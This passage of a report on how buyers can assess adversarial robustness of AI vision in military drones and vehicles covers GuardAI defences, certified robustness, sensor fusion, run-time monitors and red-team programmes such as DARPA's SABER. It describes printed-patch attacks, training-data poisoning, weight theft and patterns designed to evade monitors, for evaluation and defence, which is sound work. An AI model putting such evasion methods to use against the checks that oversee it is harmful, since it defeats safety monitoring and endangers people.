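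Early results from GuardAI show why this matters. GuardAI is an EU research project on AI in drones, connected cars and 5G networks that runs from October 2024 to September 2027, as Savva, Demirel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Enhancing Resilience, Efficiency, and Trustworthiness of Edge AI in Safety-Critical Systems (GuardAI)*. One of its defences, VisionGuard, cleans each picture before the classifier receives it. It adds random noise and then uses a diffusion model, the type of model behind many image generators, to remove the noise and, ideally, the attacker's changes as well. Pikoulis, Mavrokefalidis and Lalos (2026), in *Report on adversarial, context-aware and anomaly detection techniques*, give these accuracies for classifying aerial photographs:

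| | No attack | PGD attack | CW attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 87.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Standard diffusion cleaning | 71.2% | 65.9% | 62.7% |
| VisionGuard | 70.9% | 63.0% | 64.0% |

PGD and CW are standard methods of finding small changes, spread over the whole picture, that make a model err. VisionGuard restores most of the accuracy lost to these attacks, but lowers accuracy by 16 percentage points on pictures that haven't been attacked. By these figures, it improves average accuracy only if an opponent attacks more than about one picture in five. A buyer may still want it, because the attacked pictures may be the ones that matter most, but should ask for accuracy figures both with and without attacks.

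The aerial tests did not include an attack adapted to VisionGuard. Pikoulis and colleagues ran one on a model that judged whether people in photographs were smiling. VisionGuard kept 78.4% accuracy, against 55.7% for standard diffusion cleaning. The researchers attribute the difference to VisionGuard's fixed cleaning process, which hides the model's gradients from the attacker. Gradients show how the output responds to a small change in each pixel, and many attacks use them to find an effective change. Hiding them hinders these attacks but may leave the model vulnerable to others. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner found that seven of nine recently published defences relied on this effect, and they broke six completely and one partly. The 78.4% is therefore best treated as an upper estimate until someone tests VisionGuard with attacks that need no gradients.

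GuardAI's patch tests lack a different kind of check. Pikoulis and colleagues put square patches on objects in drone footage, and the detector's average precision fell from 0.993 to below 0.36 with every type of patch. Plain grey squares, 64 pixels wide, had a success rate of 57.7%, and squares of random colours 47.2%. Neither pattern was designed to fool the detector, so covering small objects may account for much of the effect. A supplier who tests a defence against patches should include a plain square as a control, as Shrestha and colleagues did with their roof designs.

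Another GuardAI method, SaliSAM, finds the region that most influences the detector and paints over it. With one patch per picture, it recovered 85.8% of successfully attacked pictures in a collection of photographs of people and 56.3% in a more varied collection. It spoiled 1.0% and 2.4% of clean pictures, respectively. The tests varied the number and shape of the patches, but not how much the attacker knew about SaliSAM.

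Testers also need the compressed version of the model that will run on the aircraft. Adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacked images with the correct labels, is one of the more effective defences. But Savva and colleagues point out that it loses much of its effect when developers compress the model's parameters from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers.

### What a number of trials proves

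If a drone completes 60 independent runs without a failure, its true failure rate is below about 5% at 95% confidence, by the formula used earlier for printed patches. One failure in 60 runs raises that limit to 7.7%. To show a rate below 5% despite one failure, the supplier needs 93 runs. A supplier that fixes the fault and reruns the failed trial can't claim 60 out of 60, because the repaired model is a new model that needs its own trials.

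A supplier can also mislead buyers by repeating the whole series until it succeeds. A drone that fails 5% of the time has a 4.6% chance of completing 60 runs without a failure. If the supplier runs ten such series, the chance that at least one is perfect is about 38%. Buyers can prevent this by requiring the supplier to announce each series in advance and report all of them.

The number of patterns may matter more than the number of runs. If testers used six patterns for ten runs each, they sampled only six patterns. Even if none of the six ever worked, by the same arithmetic up to 39% of similar patterns could. With 60 different patterns, the limit is again about 5%.

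Even this limit applies only to attacks like those the testers tried. An opponent also looks for a pattern that works and then uses it every time, so a 5% limit on the share of successful patterns doesn't mean that a drone on patrol will be deceived in fewer than 5% of encounters.

### Certified robustness

Certified robustness replaces sampling of attacks with a mathematical guarantee that a model's output cannot change within a stated limit on the input change. The best-known method for large image classifiers is randomised smoothing. The software makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, and returns the label that the classifier gives most often. This label stays the same as long as the attacker's total change to the picture is smaller than a radius R:

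$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The probability that the classifier gives a noisy copy the winning label is at least pA, and the probability of any other label is at most pB. Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. R is a Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, which range from 0 to 1.

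With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the two inverse values are about 1.28 and −1.28, so R is about 0.64. A colour patch of 50 by 50 pixels contains 7,500 values. Changing each by 0.5 moves the picture a distance of

$$0.5 \times \sqrt{7500} \approx 43$$

which is 68 times the radius. The guarantee doesn't even cover changing the three colour values of one pixel by 0.5, a distance of 0.87.

Adding more noise won't close this gap. The supplier has to estimate pA from a finite number of copies, and even if 100,000 copies all receive the same label, the radius at 99.9% confidence is only about 3.8σ. A radius of 43 would require noise with a standard deviation more than 11 times the full range of brightness, which would make the image unrecognisable.

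A drone's perception may still withstand a change outside the certified radius, but the certificate does not guarantee this. The guarantee is most relevant to attacks that make faint changes to the digital picture, but an attacker who can alter the picture usually has no reason to keep the changes faint. For example, someone who controls a drone's video link can replace the whole picture.

### Certificates for patches

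A patch certificate assumes instead that the attacker can change the pixels in one small region however he likes but can't change the rest. PatchCleanser, published in 2022, is the usual starting point. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) apply it to German traffic signs in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*. They use 36 square masks, spaced so that at least one completely covers a patch of up to 2.4% of the picture, wherever it is.

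The software first classifies the picture 36 times, with a different mask each time. If all the answers agree, it returns that answer. If they disagree, it takes each mask that gave a minority answer and adds every other mask in turn. It returns the minority answer only if adding a second mask never changes it, and otherwise returns the majority answer.

To certify a test picture, the supplier applies each mask alone and every pair of masks to the clean version, 666 combinations in all. If the classifier is right every time, no patch of the permitted size can change the final answer. One mask always hides the patch, so the classifier gives the true label for that masked picture. A wrong minority answer is rejected in the second round, because one of the masks added then also hides the patch.

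With a normally trained model, Saxena and colleagues could certify only 4.8% of their 2,000 test pictures of traffic signs. A mask over the middle of a speed-limit sign hides the digits, so 30, 50 and 80 look the same. Training the model on masked pictures raised the certified share to 60.0% but lowered accuracy on clean pictures, with the defence running, from 96.1% to 93.7%.

When tested with digital patches, the improved system was right 85.7% of the time, but Saxena and colleagues had designed those patches against the undefended model. An adaptive attacker might do better, but the certificate guarantees at least 60.0% accuracy on these pictures against any patch of the permitted size, which is its main advantage over a test score.

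Results on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, are similar. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that PatchCleanser certifies 62.1% of test pictures against patches covering about 2% of the picture. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports 53.4% for PatchCURE, a faster successor. Both methods classify more than 80% of clean pictures correctly.

Lyu and colleagues report a higher figure, 75.5%, for their method, which needs only one round of masks. It would be unwise to rely on this figure, because they prove that the masks cover every patch position but not that the vote always picks the right label. Under the rule they describe, the true label wins if it gets exactly the expected number of votes. If it gets one more, the label with the majority of votes wins, and the patch may control those votes.

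These certificates apply to clean test pictures whose labels the supplier knows. In service, it is unknown whether a drone's picture already contains a patch. Zhou and colleagues prove that earlier masking methods can never certify a picture once a patch has changed the model's answer. Their method, MRCert, uses up to four masks at once. It gave correct, certified answers for 35.1% of successfully attacked ImageNet pictures with patches 16 pixels wide, and 24.8% with patches 32 pixels wide.

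Unmanned systems mostly need detectors, which have to find objects as well as name them, and the guarantees for detectors are weaker. *DetectorGuard* (2021) introduced the first provable defence against patches that hide objects. Even with an otherwise perfect detector, it could guarantee detection of only 2.1% to 8.3% of objects, depending on the dataset, when the patch lay on the object. *ObjectSeeker* (2022) reached 68.0% on one dataset, but that figure is for patches that cover 1% of the picture and lie far from the object. It does not apply to a pattern on a truck's roof, which lies on the object. Neither method covers the umbrella attack, because the tracker still finds the person and only the size of the box is wrong.

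The permitted patch size is also a share of the image, so the guarantee can stop applying as the camera gets closer. A pattern that fills 1% of the image from 10 metres fills 4% from 5 metres. A supplier should therefore convert the certificate into a physical patch size and a minimum distance.

The computing load is high, but it depends on when the supplier runs the checks. Saxena and colleagues' design takes 666 runs of the model to certify a picture. In flight, 36 runs are enough when all the masked answers agree, but a camera that delivers ten frames a second still requires 360 runs a second. Zhou and colleagues needed 34 hours on one graphics card to certify the 50,000 pictures in ImageNet's validation set, or about two and a half seconds per picture.

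### Formal verification

In formal verification, a solver tries to prove a statement about a network for every input in a stated range. For example, the statement might be that a picture keeps its label whenever each pixel changes by at most ε. The simplest solvers calculate the range of values each neuron can produce. If one input lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and another between 0.1 and 0.3, a neuron that computes twice the first minus the second must produce a value between 0.5 and 1.1. The solver repeats this layer by layer. If the lowest possible score for the right label is above the highest possible score for every other label, the solver has proved the statement.

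The ranges usually become too wide as they pass through the network, because this method ignores how the values depend on each other. More exact solvers divide the problem into cases, but the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. A solver therefore ends with a proof, an input that disproves the statement, or no answer in the time available. A supplier should report how often each outcome occurred, since listing only the proofs hides the failures.

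In 2017 researchers at Stanford University used such a solver on experimental networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 neurons and five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft. A vision model may have more than 100,000 inputs and many millions of parameters. Patches make the task even harder, because every pixel inside them can take any value. The earliest patch certificates passed ranges of values through the network, and Zhou and colleagues describe this method as too hard to scale up.

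The solver also needs an exact description of the permitted inputs. An engineer can easily specify that each pixel changes by at most 2%, but no agreed formula covers everything a person could print and hold up in front of a lens. Suppliers can often achieve more by verifying the simpler software around the model. For a drone that follows people, they could prove that, whatever the tracker reports, the flight software never commands forward flight when a rangefinder reads less than 8 metres.

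### Combining sensors

A second sensor helps if the attacker can't easily deceive it in the same way. Walter and colleagues tested this with data from an uncrewed boat, collected off Plymouth between 2022 and 2024. Separate detectors processed the camera picture, the radar display and the AIS messages. The fused system then checked whether other sensors also reported the contact, whether the positions agreed, and whether details such as the vessel's size matched. Each check raised or lowered a detector's original confidence C by a fixed amount:

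$$C' = C + s_1\delta_1 + s_2\delta_2 + s_3\delta_3$$

Here C′ is the new confidence, δ is the size of the adjustment for each of the three checks, and s is +1 if the contact passes that check and −1 if it fails. The system keeps the confidence between 0 and 1.

The researchers scored each system by its mean squared error, the average squared difference between its confidence that a contact is real and the correct value (1 for a real contact, 0 for a false one). A perfect system has an error of 0.

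| Test | Separate detectors | Fused system | Conventional defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.171 | 0.121 | Not tested |
| Changes spread over the image | 0.499 | 0.323 | 0.195 (JPEG compression) |
| Patch aimed at the camera's detector | 0.254 | 0.000 | 0.199 (adversarial training) |
| One false AIS or radar contact | 0.513 | 0.000 | Not tested |
| Three false contacts | 0.645 | 0.514 | Not tested |
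| Five false contacts | 0.622 | 0.444 | Not tested |

The test used 300 scenes without an attack and 100 for each number of false contacts. Fusion removed a single false contact completely, but reduced the error by only 20% with three and 29% with five. False contacts may count as evidence for one another. Ordinary JPEG compression worked better than fusion against changes spread over the image, but its results varied more, and Walter and colleagues warn that it can erase small, distant boats.

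None of the attacks was fully adaptive. The researchers designed the image changes and patches to raise the detectors' confidence, not the fused score. All the attacks produced false detections of objects that weren't there, so the results don't show whether fusion would help detect a camouflaged boat. Fusion also increased the processing time per scene from 0.10 to 0.28 seconds on a computer with a fairly powerful graphics card.

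Checking one sensor against another can remove phantoms, but it can also count against a real object that only one sensor detects. Walter and colleagues' system discounts a camera contact that the radar doesn't confirm if the object is large enough and close enough for radar to detect. Radar may not detect a kayak, so the system has to rely on the camera for objects that small, and it would treat a small phantom the same way.

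GuardAI's first fusion result is weaker evidence of resistance to attack than it looks. Savva and colleagues combined an ordinary camera with an infrared one to detect vehicles from a drone, preferring the infrared result where the two cameras' bounding boxes overlapped by more than half. Adding the infrared camera raised mean average precision from 39.9% to 53.3% without noise, and from 16.2% to 20.9% with it. But noise reduced the pair's score to 39% of its original value, against 41% for the ordinary camera alone. The diagram of the experiment labels the noise an adversarial attack, but it was random rather than designed to fool the detector.

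The project also compares camera images with satellite images to correct a false position. In tests with a car, this cut an initial error of 8 metres by more than 66%, but an error of 15 metres by only about 20%. A spoofer can shift a position by far more than 15 metres, so the method has not yet been shown to withstand spoofing.

Lopez Pellicer and colleagues warn that fusion can amplify an attack. If a system treats agreement between sensors as proof, an attacker who deceives two of them makes it more confident in its error than it would be without fusion. The lidar and camera phantom described earlier relied on this trust.

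### Run-time monitors

A run-time monitor is separate software that watches a system in use and triggers a safe response when something looks wrong. To evaluate one, testers measure how many attacks it catches, how often it raises false alarms and how quickly it reacts. They also check whether the response is safe for the vehicle and its surroundings, because a fixed-wing drone can't hover as a quadcopter can, and a robot that stops in the middle of a road may cause an accident.

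Some monitors estimate how much confidence the model's output warrants. GuardAI's GUIDE adds a second, smaller model trained to detect when the main one is unreliable. Savva and colleagues report that, on standard image collections, it accepted about 87% of ordinary pictures and no more than 5% of attacked ones. That is a good separation, but rejecting about 13% of ordinary pictures would mean more than one rejection a second on a camera delivering ten frames a second.

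Requiring five rejections in a row would reduce false alarms to roughly one an hour if frames were independent, but neighbouring frames look alike, so the true rate would be higher. The half-second delay also gives an attack time to work. Testers have to try patterns designed to evade the monitor, because the motion check in the umbrella experiments caught most ordinary attacks but almost none that were designed to evade it.

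Monitors are harder to evade if they measure something the attacker's pattern doesn't affect. Suppose a drone follows people at 10 metres and stops whenever a rangefinder reads less than 8 metres. An umbrella with a pattern that shrinks the tracker's bounding box can still draw the drone 2 metres closer, but a better pattern can't draw it any further unless the attacker also deceives the rangefinder.

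Processing speed limits what a supplier can run on board. On a small Nvidia computer of the kind used on drones, the compressed version of VisionGuard took 3.1 seconds to clean one larger picture, compared with more than three and a half minutes for the standard method. A drone flying at 10 metres a second would travel 31 metres in 3.1 seconds. LightPure, a simpler GuardAI cleaner for road pictures, cleaned 17 frames a second in Pikoulis and colleagues' tests.

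### An assurance case for a tracking drone

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. It makes the supplier say what each piece of evidence is for. Suppose that the port authority from the first section wants a drone to follow intruders by day, 10 metres behind them. The supplier's main claim is that someone carrying a printed pattern can neither shake off the drone nor bring it within 5 metres. It might support the claim like this:

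| Supporting claim | Evidence | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The threat model fits the port | Review of published attacks; interviews with guards | Intruders may bring something else, such as a projector |
| The tracker keeps following the right person (weakest link) | 60 successful runs, each against a different pattern made with a copy of the tracker | A new pattern may work every time |
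| The drone stays at least 5 metres away even if the tracker is wrong | Proof that the software brakes at 8 metres; flights with false tracker output | The rangefinder may fail or miss the person |
| The drone in service matches the one tested | Signed software; new attack tests after each retraining | The camera or lens may change |

The second claim is the weakest because it depends on the tracker alone. The rangefinder still stops the drone if the tracker draws the box too small, but it can't find the intruder again if the tracker switches to the wrong person. More test runs with the same patterns would add little evidence. The supplier could add an infrared camera and test attacks on both cameras at once, or claim only that the drone calls a guard as soon as it may have lost the intruder.

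The case as a whole is also less certain than its parts. If the supplier has 95% confidence in each of the four supporting claims, its confidence that all four hold could be as low as 80%. An assessor should look for evidence against each claim as well as for it, since a supplier can easily fill a table like this with favourable results.

### Technical standards

Several standards cover the methods in this section, but they mostly fix how a supplier works and reports:

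| Document | Subject | What conformity establishes |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 (2021) | Overview of ways to assess the robustness of neural networks | Nothing, because it is an informative report without requirements |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) | Using formal methods to assess that robustness | The supplier followed the method for stating and checking a property |
| ASTM F3269 | Run-time assurance for aircraft with complex functions | The design separates the complex function from the monitor and the safe response |
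| ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 | Assurance cases | The case has the required structure and contents |
| UL 4600 | Safety of autonomous products | The supplier has a safety case that covers the required topics |

A third part of the ISO/IEC 24029 series, on statistical methods, has been in preparation. None of the documents in the table sets a maximum success rate for attacks that use printed patterns. A supplier could conform to ISO/IEC 24029-2 by proving that a detector tolerates tiny changes in brightness, even if the detector misses a truck with a printed pattern on its roof.

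Accreditation likewise shows that a laboratory is competent to carry out a test, but not that the test is hard enough. A buyer who cites one of these standards in a contract therefore also has to specify the property to prove, the attacks to try, what the attacker is assumed to know and the result that counts as a pass.

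## Why test results may not hold in the field

Laboratory results can mislead a buyer in either direction. A drone that passes every test in the previous section can still miss a truck disguised with an enemy's pattern, because its defences were never tested against that enemy. The weaknesses of a drone that fails every test may also never be exploited in service, since an attack that works in the laboratory may not work outdoors.

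### Errors in both directions

DARPA's 2025 call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, argues that published attacks may overstate the danger. Researchers have often assumed that the attacker has the model's weights and controls its input exactly. They seldom explain how the attacker would get the weights out of a military system, or how an attack pattern would keep working as the drone and its target move, the light changes and the camera processes the image. DARPA therefore treats the published results as an upper bound on the danger and considers it an open question whether attacks reach it in practice.

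An invented example shows how much the assumptions matter. Suppose an attack succeeds in 80% of laboratory trials (s), but works only if the opponent has a copy of the right model, which has a probability of 50% (a). Suppose also that the drone sees the pattern from a workable angle on 40% of its passes (v). The attack then succeeds on 16% of passes, a fifth of the laboratory rate. But a patrol drone passes the same place many times. If the passes are otherwise independent, the chance that the attack works at least once in n passes is

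$$P = a\left[1-(1-vs)^n\right]$$

which comes to about 49% for ten passes. A commander who needs only one good look at the truck can be fairly relaxed about this, but a single error by an armed drone may kill someone.

Attacks could be more effective in the field than in laboratory tests, because the tests mostly cover attacks on the model alone. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, SABER's manager, the Army officer Nathaniel Bastian, lists other targets, including the sensors, the data links and the pipeline that trains the model. An opponent could break into a developer's computer, steal the model's weights and print a pattern designed to fool that model. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) quotes Bastian as saying that researchers haven't fully explored how an adversary might combine such methods.

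Tests tend to overstate how well defences work. Some testers reuse a fixed set of attacks, whereas a real opponent can study the defence and adapt. Tests in familiar surroundings can also miss a weakness. DARPA gives the example of an attacker who poisons the training data so that the model fails in one particular environment but still does well on test ranges. Testers can reduce this risk by using places that the training data doesn't cover, but they can't test everywhere an army might fight.

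### How SABER works

DARPA designed SABER to attack complete vehicles under realistic conditions, using three teams. Contractors develop the attack tools and combine them into one toolkit. Developers of existing military vehicles supply the systems to be tested. A government team plans the exercises, carries out the attacks alongside the contractors, and assesses the effect. Because the government team assesses its own attacks, an outside check on its scoring would be useful.

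The programme includes two exercises of nine months each:

| | First exercise | Second exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Autonomous ground vehicle | Rotary-wing drone |
| Likely sensors | Optical and thermal cameras, GPS, lidar, radar | Optical and thermal cameras |
| Task | Cross terrain to a set goal | Complete a reconnaissance or strike mission |
| Attackers' aim | Lower the average speed | Lower the success rate |

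The attackers may print patterns, interfere with sensors, break into computers or try to poison the retraining data, as long as the harm comes through the AI. For example, they may steal a model's weights to design a better pattern, but they may not take over the steering directly. DARPA excludes generative AI from the exercises, so the results will not show whether a robot with a vision-language model would obey a printed sign.

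According to the call for proposals, the attackers get no passwords, planted backdoors or model weights in advance. But DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) states that they will receive general information about each vehicle, and that DARPA will experiment with several levels of access, from white-box to what it calls "hidden-box". Comparing these levels could be the most useful part of the programme for buyers. If an attack halves a vehicle's speed when the attackers have the weights but barely slows it when they don't, the buyer learns how much protection it gains by keeping the weights secret, and how much would change if the enemy captured a vehicle.

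DARPA also plans to vary how conspicuous the attacks are and to consider the decisions of a person supervising the vehicle. Laboratory tests seldom include an operator who might notice that something is wrong. The programme does not cover improving the vehicles' defences, although the attackers will share what they learn with the developers.

SABER could also fill some gaps in the testing system. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, told prospective bidders that the Pentagon had no test ground for this kind of work and no proper guidelines for certifying AI red teams. Buyers therefore had no official way to tell whether a red team was any good. Bastian has named the Pentagon's test office as a partner, but the staff cuts described earlier may make it harder for that office to adopt SABER's method.

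### SABER's schedule and results

The programme lasts 24 months: four for preparation, nine for each of its two exercises and two to finish. Each exercise has four experiments of about a week, in its first, third, sixth and ninth months. The attackers use only existing tools in the first one, which gives a baseline for judging the new tools.

DARPA published the call in March 2025 and awarded the contracts almost a year later. BAE Systems received $3.9 million on 1 February 2026, according to SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026). Lockheed Martin's contract, worth up to $4.7 million, runs from the same day until 31 January 2028, according to HigherGov's *HR001126CE029* (2026). In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract. It is leading the work on physical attacks.

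The table below shows when each experiment takes place if February 2026 was the first month. The last column gives DARPA's target for the red team's score, which the next part explains.

| Experiment | Ground vehicle | Drone | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | June 2026 | March 2027 | Sets the baseline |
| Second | August 2026 | May 2027 | 10% above baseline |
| Third | November 2026 | August 2027 | 20% above baseline |
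| Fourth | February 2027 | November 2027 | 40% above baseline |

By this estimate, the attackers had finished three of the four ground experiments by early December 2026. DARPA does not appear to have published any results or confirmed that the exercises are on schedule. Outsiders may never see the details, because participants need a secret clearance and must get DARPA's approval before publishing anything. Allied governments and suppliers that want to learn from SABER will probably have to ask the Pentagon directly.

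### What the SABER score measures

DARPA measures the red team by its AI Red Team Effectiveness (ARTE):

$$\text{ARTE} = \frac{1}{\theta_P P + \theta_T T + \theta_C C}$$

P is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. If a vehicle averages 20 km/h normally and 16 km/h under attack, P is 0.8. T and C are the time and cost of preparing and delivering the attack, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The weights θ reflect how much each factor matters in the exercise and add up to 1.

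For example, suppose the weights are 0.5 for performance and 0.25 each for time and cost, with P = 0.8, T = 0.6 and C = 0.4. The denominator is 0.40 + 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.65, so ARTE is about 1.54. If a better attack lowers P to 0.5 at the same time and cost, the denominator falls to 0.5 and ARTE rises 30% to 2.0. That is enough for DARPA's third target but not the fourth. To reach 40%, the attackers would have to lower P to about 0.43.

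The attackers could also raise the score without doing any more harm. If P stays at 0.8 and they halve both time and cost, ARTE rises 24% to 1.90. An attack that took no time, cost nothing and had no effect would score 2.0, the same as the one that halved the vehicle's performance. DARPA intends the metric to reveal trade-offs between the three quantities, and rewarding cheap attacks is reasonable for that purpose, since an enemy can use them often. But a reader who sees only the final score can't tell whether an attack did much damage or was just quick and cheap.

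Bastian's slides could add to the confusion because they call the inverse of the score a proxy for security risk, yet the inverse falls as attacks get better. It would be more natural to read it as a measure of the vehicle's resistance. For the drone exercise, the slides also list the success rate without an attack next to the failure rate with one. If P were the failure rate divided by the success rate, it would rise as the drone did worse. If DARPA publishes a score for the drones, it will need to explain how it calculated P.

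ARTE grades the attackers and sets no level at which a buyer should accept or reject a vehicle. To set one, a buyer needs P on its own, the attackers' level of access and the number of runs. For example, a buyer might require a convoy robot to keep at least 90% of its normal speed when the attackers have a copy of its model. Even then, average speed would measure some attacks better than others. A vehicle that detects a phantom obstacle brakes, which lowers its average speed, but one that fails to detect a ditch may drive into it without slowing down first.

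### The AUKUS trials

Australia, Britain and the United States, which cooperate on military technology under the AUKUS pact, attacked autonomous vehicles in an outdoor trial before DARPA announced SABER. The trial, called TORVICE, ran from 4 September to 5 October 2023 at the Cultana Training Area in South Australia. Savage's *AUKUS partners trial autonomous systems in Australia* lists two British Viking ground robots, plus a Jeep and two Ford Raptors that carried a US Army autonomy system.

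The unarmed vehicles stood in for rocket launchers and other ground systems. Australian scientists attacked them with electronic warfare, electro-optical means and interference with navigation and timing signals, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *AUKUS Defense Scientists Test Robotic Vehicles* (2024). *AUKUS trial advances AI and autonomy collaboration*, from the British defence ministry's laboratory, Dstl, identifies the electro-optical attacks as lasers and reports that the vehicles carried out "a large number of missions" under attack, including route reconnaissance. The Australian Department of Defence (2024) says the trial tested whether the vehicles could complete their missions and stay connected to the network.

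That makes TORVICE more realistic than most published research, because the attacks targeted whole vehicles on real missions. However, none of the three governments has published success rates, so it is impossible to say how well the vehicles performed. The official accounts also don't mention printed patterns or decoys. A laser that dazzles a camera prevents it from capturing an image, which is a different problem from a pattern that the camera captures clearly. A supplier whose vehicle took part in TORVICE could truthfully say that it had operated under attack, but a buyer would still have to ask which attacks it faced and what happened.

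Later AUKUS exercises have put more emphasis on getting the three countries' systems to work together. In late 2025, an exercise on Australia's east coast included about 30 new systems, among them an electronic deception device, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Defence tests cutting-edge autonomous capabilities during AUKUS Maritime Big Play* (2026). The announcement gives no results for the device. In March 2026, the partners tried out drones and a shared command hub on Salisbury Plain, and the department describes interoperability as a central focus. These exercises may have included attacks on perception, but there is no public evidence that they did.

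### Evidence from Ukraine

Most of the public figures on how AI-guided drones perform in combat in Ukraine come from people who make, buy or fly them. Breaking Defense reported in early 2024 that these drones had made no measurable impact on either side after more than four months of testing at the front. It also cited an independent analysis suggesting that Russia had switched off the AI guidance on its Lancet attack drone. Nobody had verified the Lancet's advertised ability to find and attack targets by itself.

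The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (June 2025) describes how a drone with machine vision stores an image of its target and then stays locked on as the target moves. The trackers in the umbrella experiments worked in much the same way, so combat drones could plausibly have similar weaknesses.

The newsletter Trench Art reports that AI guidance for the last part of an attack spread widely among small Ukrainian drones in 2025 and among longer-range ones in 2026. One programmer told Euromaidan Press that tracking, assisted navigation and visual lock-on are in use, but fully independent weapons are not (*Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*).

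The best-known figures come from CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025. It says that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. CSIS interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officers and Ukrainian and American manufacturers, so these are estimates by people with experience of the drones, some of whom also sell them. The estimates are also rough, since CSIS describes the improvement as three- to fourfold, but the two ranges are consistent with anything from 3.5 to 8 times.

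Most of that improvement, if it is real, is weak evidence that the drones can resist deception. CSIS attributes it to drones that no longer depend on a skilled pilot and an unjammed radio link. A drone that resists jamming well can still attack a plywood tank. If 30% of the apparent targets were decoys and the drones hit real and false ones equally often, a success rate of 75% would mean that only 52.5% of drones hit a real target.

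CSIS reports that AI software counters decoy and camouflage tricks that can deceive the human eye, but gives no detection rate with this claim. Elsewhere it lists difficulty in tracking camouflaged targets among the limitations that have slowed the use of AI. Both statements could be true, because software that analyses thermal images may identify a painted decoy as fake and still lose track of a tank under a net. A buyer can't infer from them how often decoys or camouflage work against the software.

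The table sorts the main statements by the kind of evidence behind them:

| Statement | Evidence |
|---|---|
| No measurable impact from AI drones by early 2024 | Press assessment after months of front-line use |
| Strike success of 70 to 80% with autonomous navigation | Estimates from interviews with officers and manufacturers |
| Target recognition at 1 km on average in combat and up to 2 km in ideal conditions | As above |
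| Software counters decoys and camouflage | General claim without a rate |
| Drones find their position by comparing the ground with satellite images | Official description by Ukraine's defence ministry |

None of these is a controlled measurement of how often an opponent deceives the software. But the recognition ranges show how much results under ideal conditions can overstate a system's performance in the field, since the average recognition distance in combat is half the best distance.

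The ministry's description, in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026), also shows how a defence against one attack can make a drone vulnerable to another. A drone that compares roads and rivers with stored satellite pictures no longer needs GPS, so jamming GPS won't stop it. But it depends on its camera and on the landscape still looking like the stored pictures. Smoke, snow or deliberate changes to landmarks might interfere with the comparison, and a test of resistance to GPS jamming would not reveal this weakness.

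### How a good result goes out of date

Even a realistic test covers only one model in one vehicle against the opponents of that time, and retraining changes the model. DARPA's *RACER’s finish line* (2026), on a programme for off-road vehicles, reports that developers can now adapt a vehicle's perception to new terrain in a day, where earlier systems took weeks. During an AUKUS trial in Britain in April 2023, engineers retrained models while the drones were in the air, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners demonstrate advanced capabilities AI trial* (2023). Forces News' *World first as UK hosts inaugural AUKUS AI and autonomy trial* (2023) adds that the models learned to recognise new targets. Retraining may remove an old weakness or introduce a new one, and nobody knows which until they test the new version.

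Compression can weaken a defence such as adversarial training even if the training data stays the same. This matters for Ukrainian firms, which favour small models that run on cheap chips, according to CSIS. If a supplier tests a detector on a workstation and later compresses it to run on a cheaper chip, the test result is for a different version from the one the drones carry.

Test results may also not hold when the sensor or vehicle changes. CSIS describes Ukrainian modules, made up of a chip, its software and sometimes a camera, that units can fit to small attack drones, long-range drones or gun turrets on ground robots. The software may be identical, but a camera on a turret a metre above the ground films a truck's side, while one on a drone films its roof. Shrestha and colleagues' patches showed how much the angle can matter, so a result from one vehicle is weak evidence about another.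 Adding a thermal camera may help against printed colours, but it also gives the opponent a second sensor to study.

CSIS writes that adversaries refine their evasion methods and that recognition models need continuous data from the field to stay accurate. It also reports that an enemy can copy captured hardware within weeks, but that encryption considerably slows the copying of software. A red-team result obtained without the model's weights therefore holds only while encryption keeps those weights from the enemy. Ukrainian engineers also build on openly available vision models, which an opponent can download and practise attacking without capturing any hardware.

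### Retesting rules and the pace of change

Most of the rules covered so far require some retesting, but few set a time limit:

| Rule or scheme | What calls for a new test or review | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Changes to a weapon or its surroundings; new countermeasures can require a new senior review | None |
| US Manual 5000.101 | Criteria that each programme sets | None |
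| British JSP 936 | An update, after which the team tests old and new behaviour | None |
| Blue List | Recurring reassessment, mainly of origin and security | Not published |
| Drone Dominance contests | The next round | About six months |
| Coons-Reed bill (not law) | Changes to the system; expiry of its approval | Approval lasts three years |

There seems to be no reliable public count of how often units in Ukraine change their drones' software. As a rough guide, the test lead for the American contests says that requirements change about every 45 days. At that rate, requirements would change four times between contests and 24 times during a three-year approval. If a unit retrained its model every night, as Hegseth's memorandum envisages, it would put about 180 versions into service between contests.

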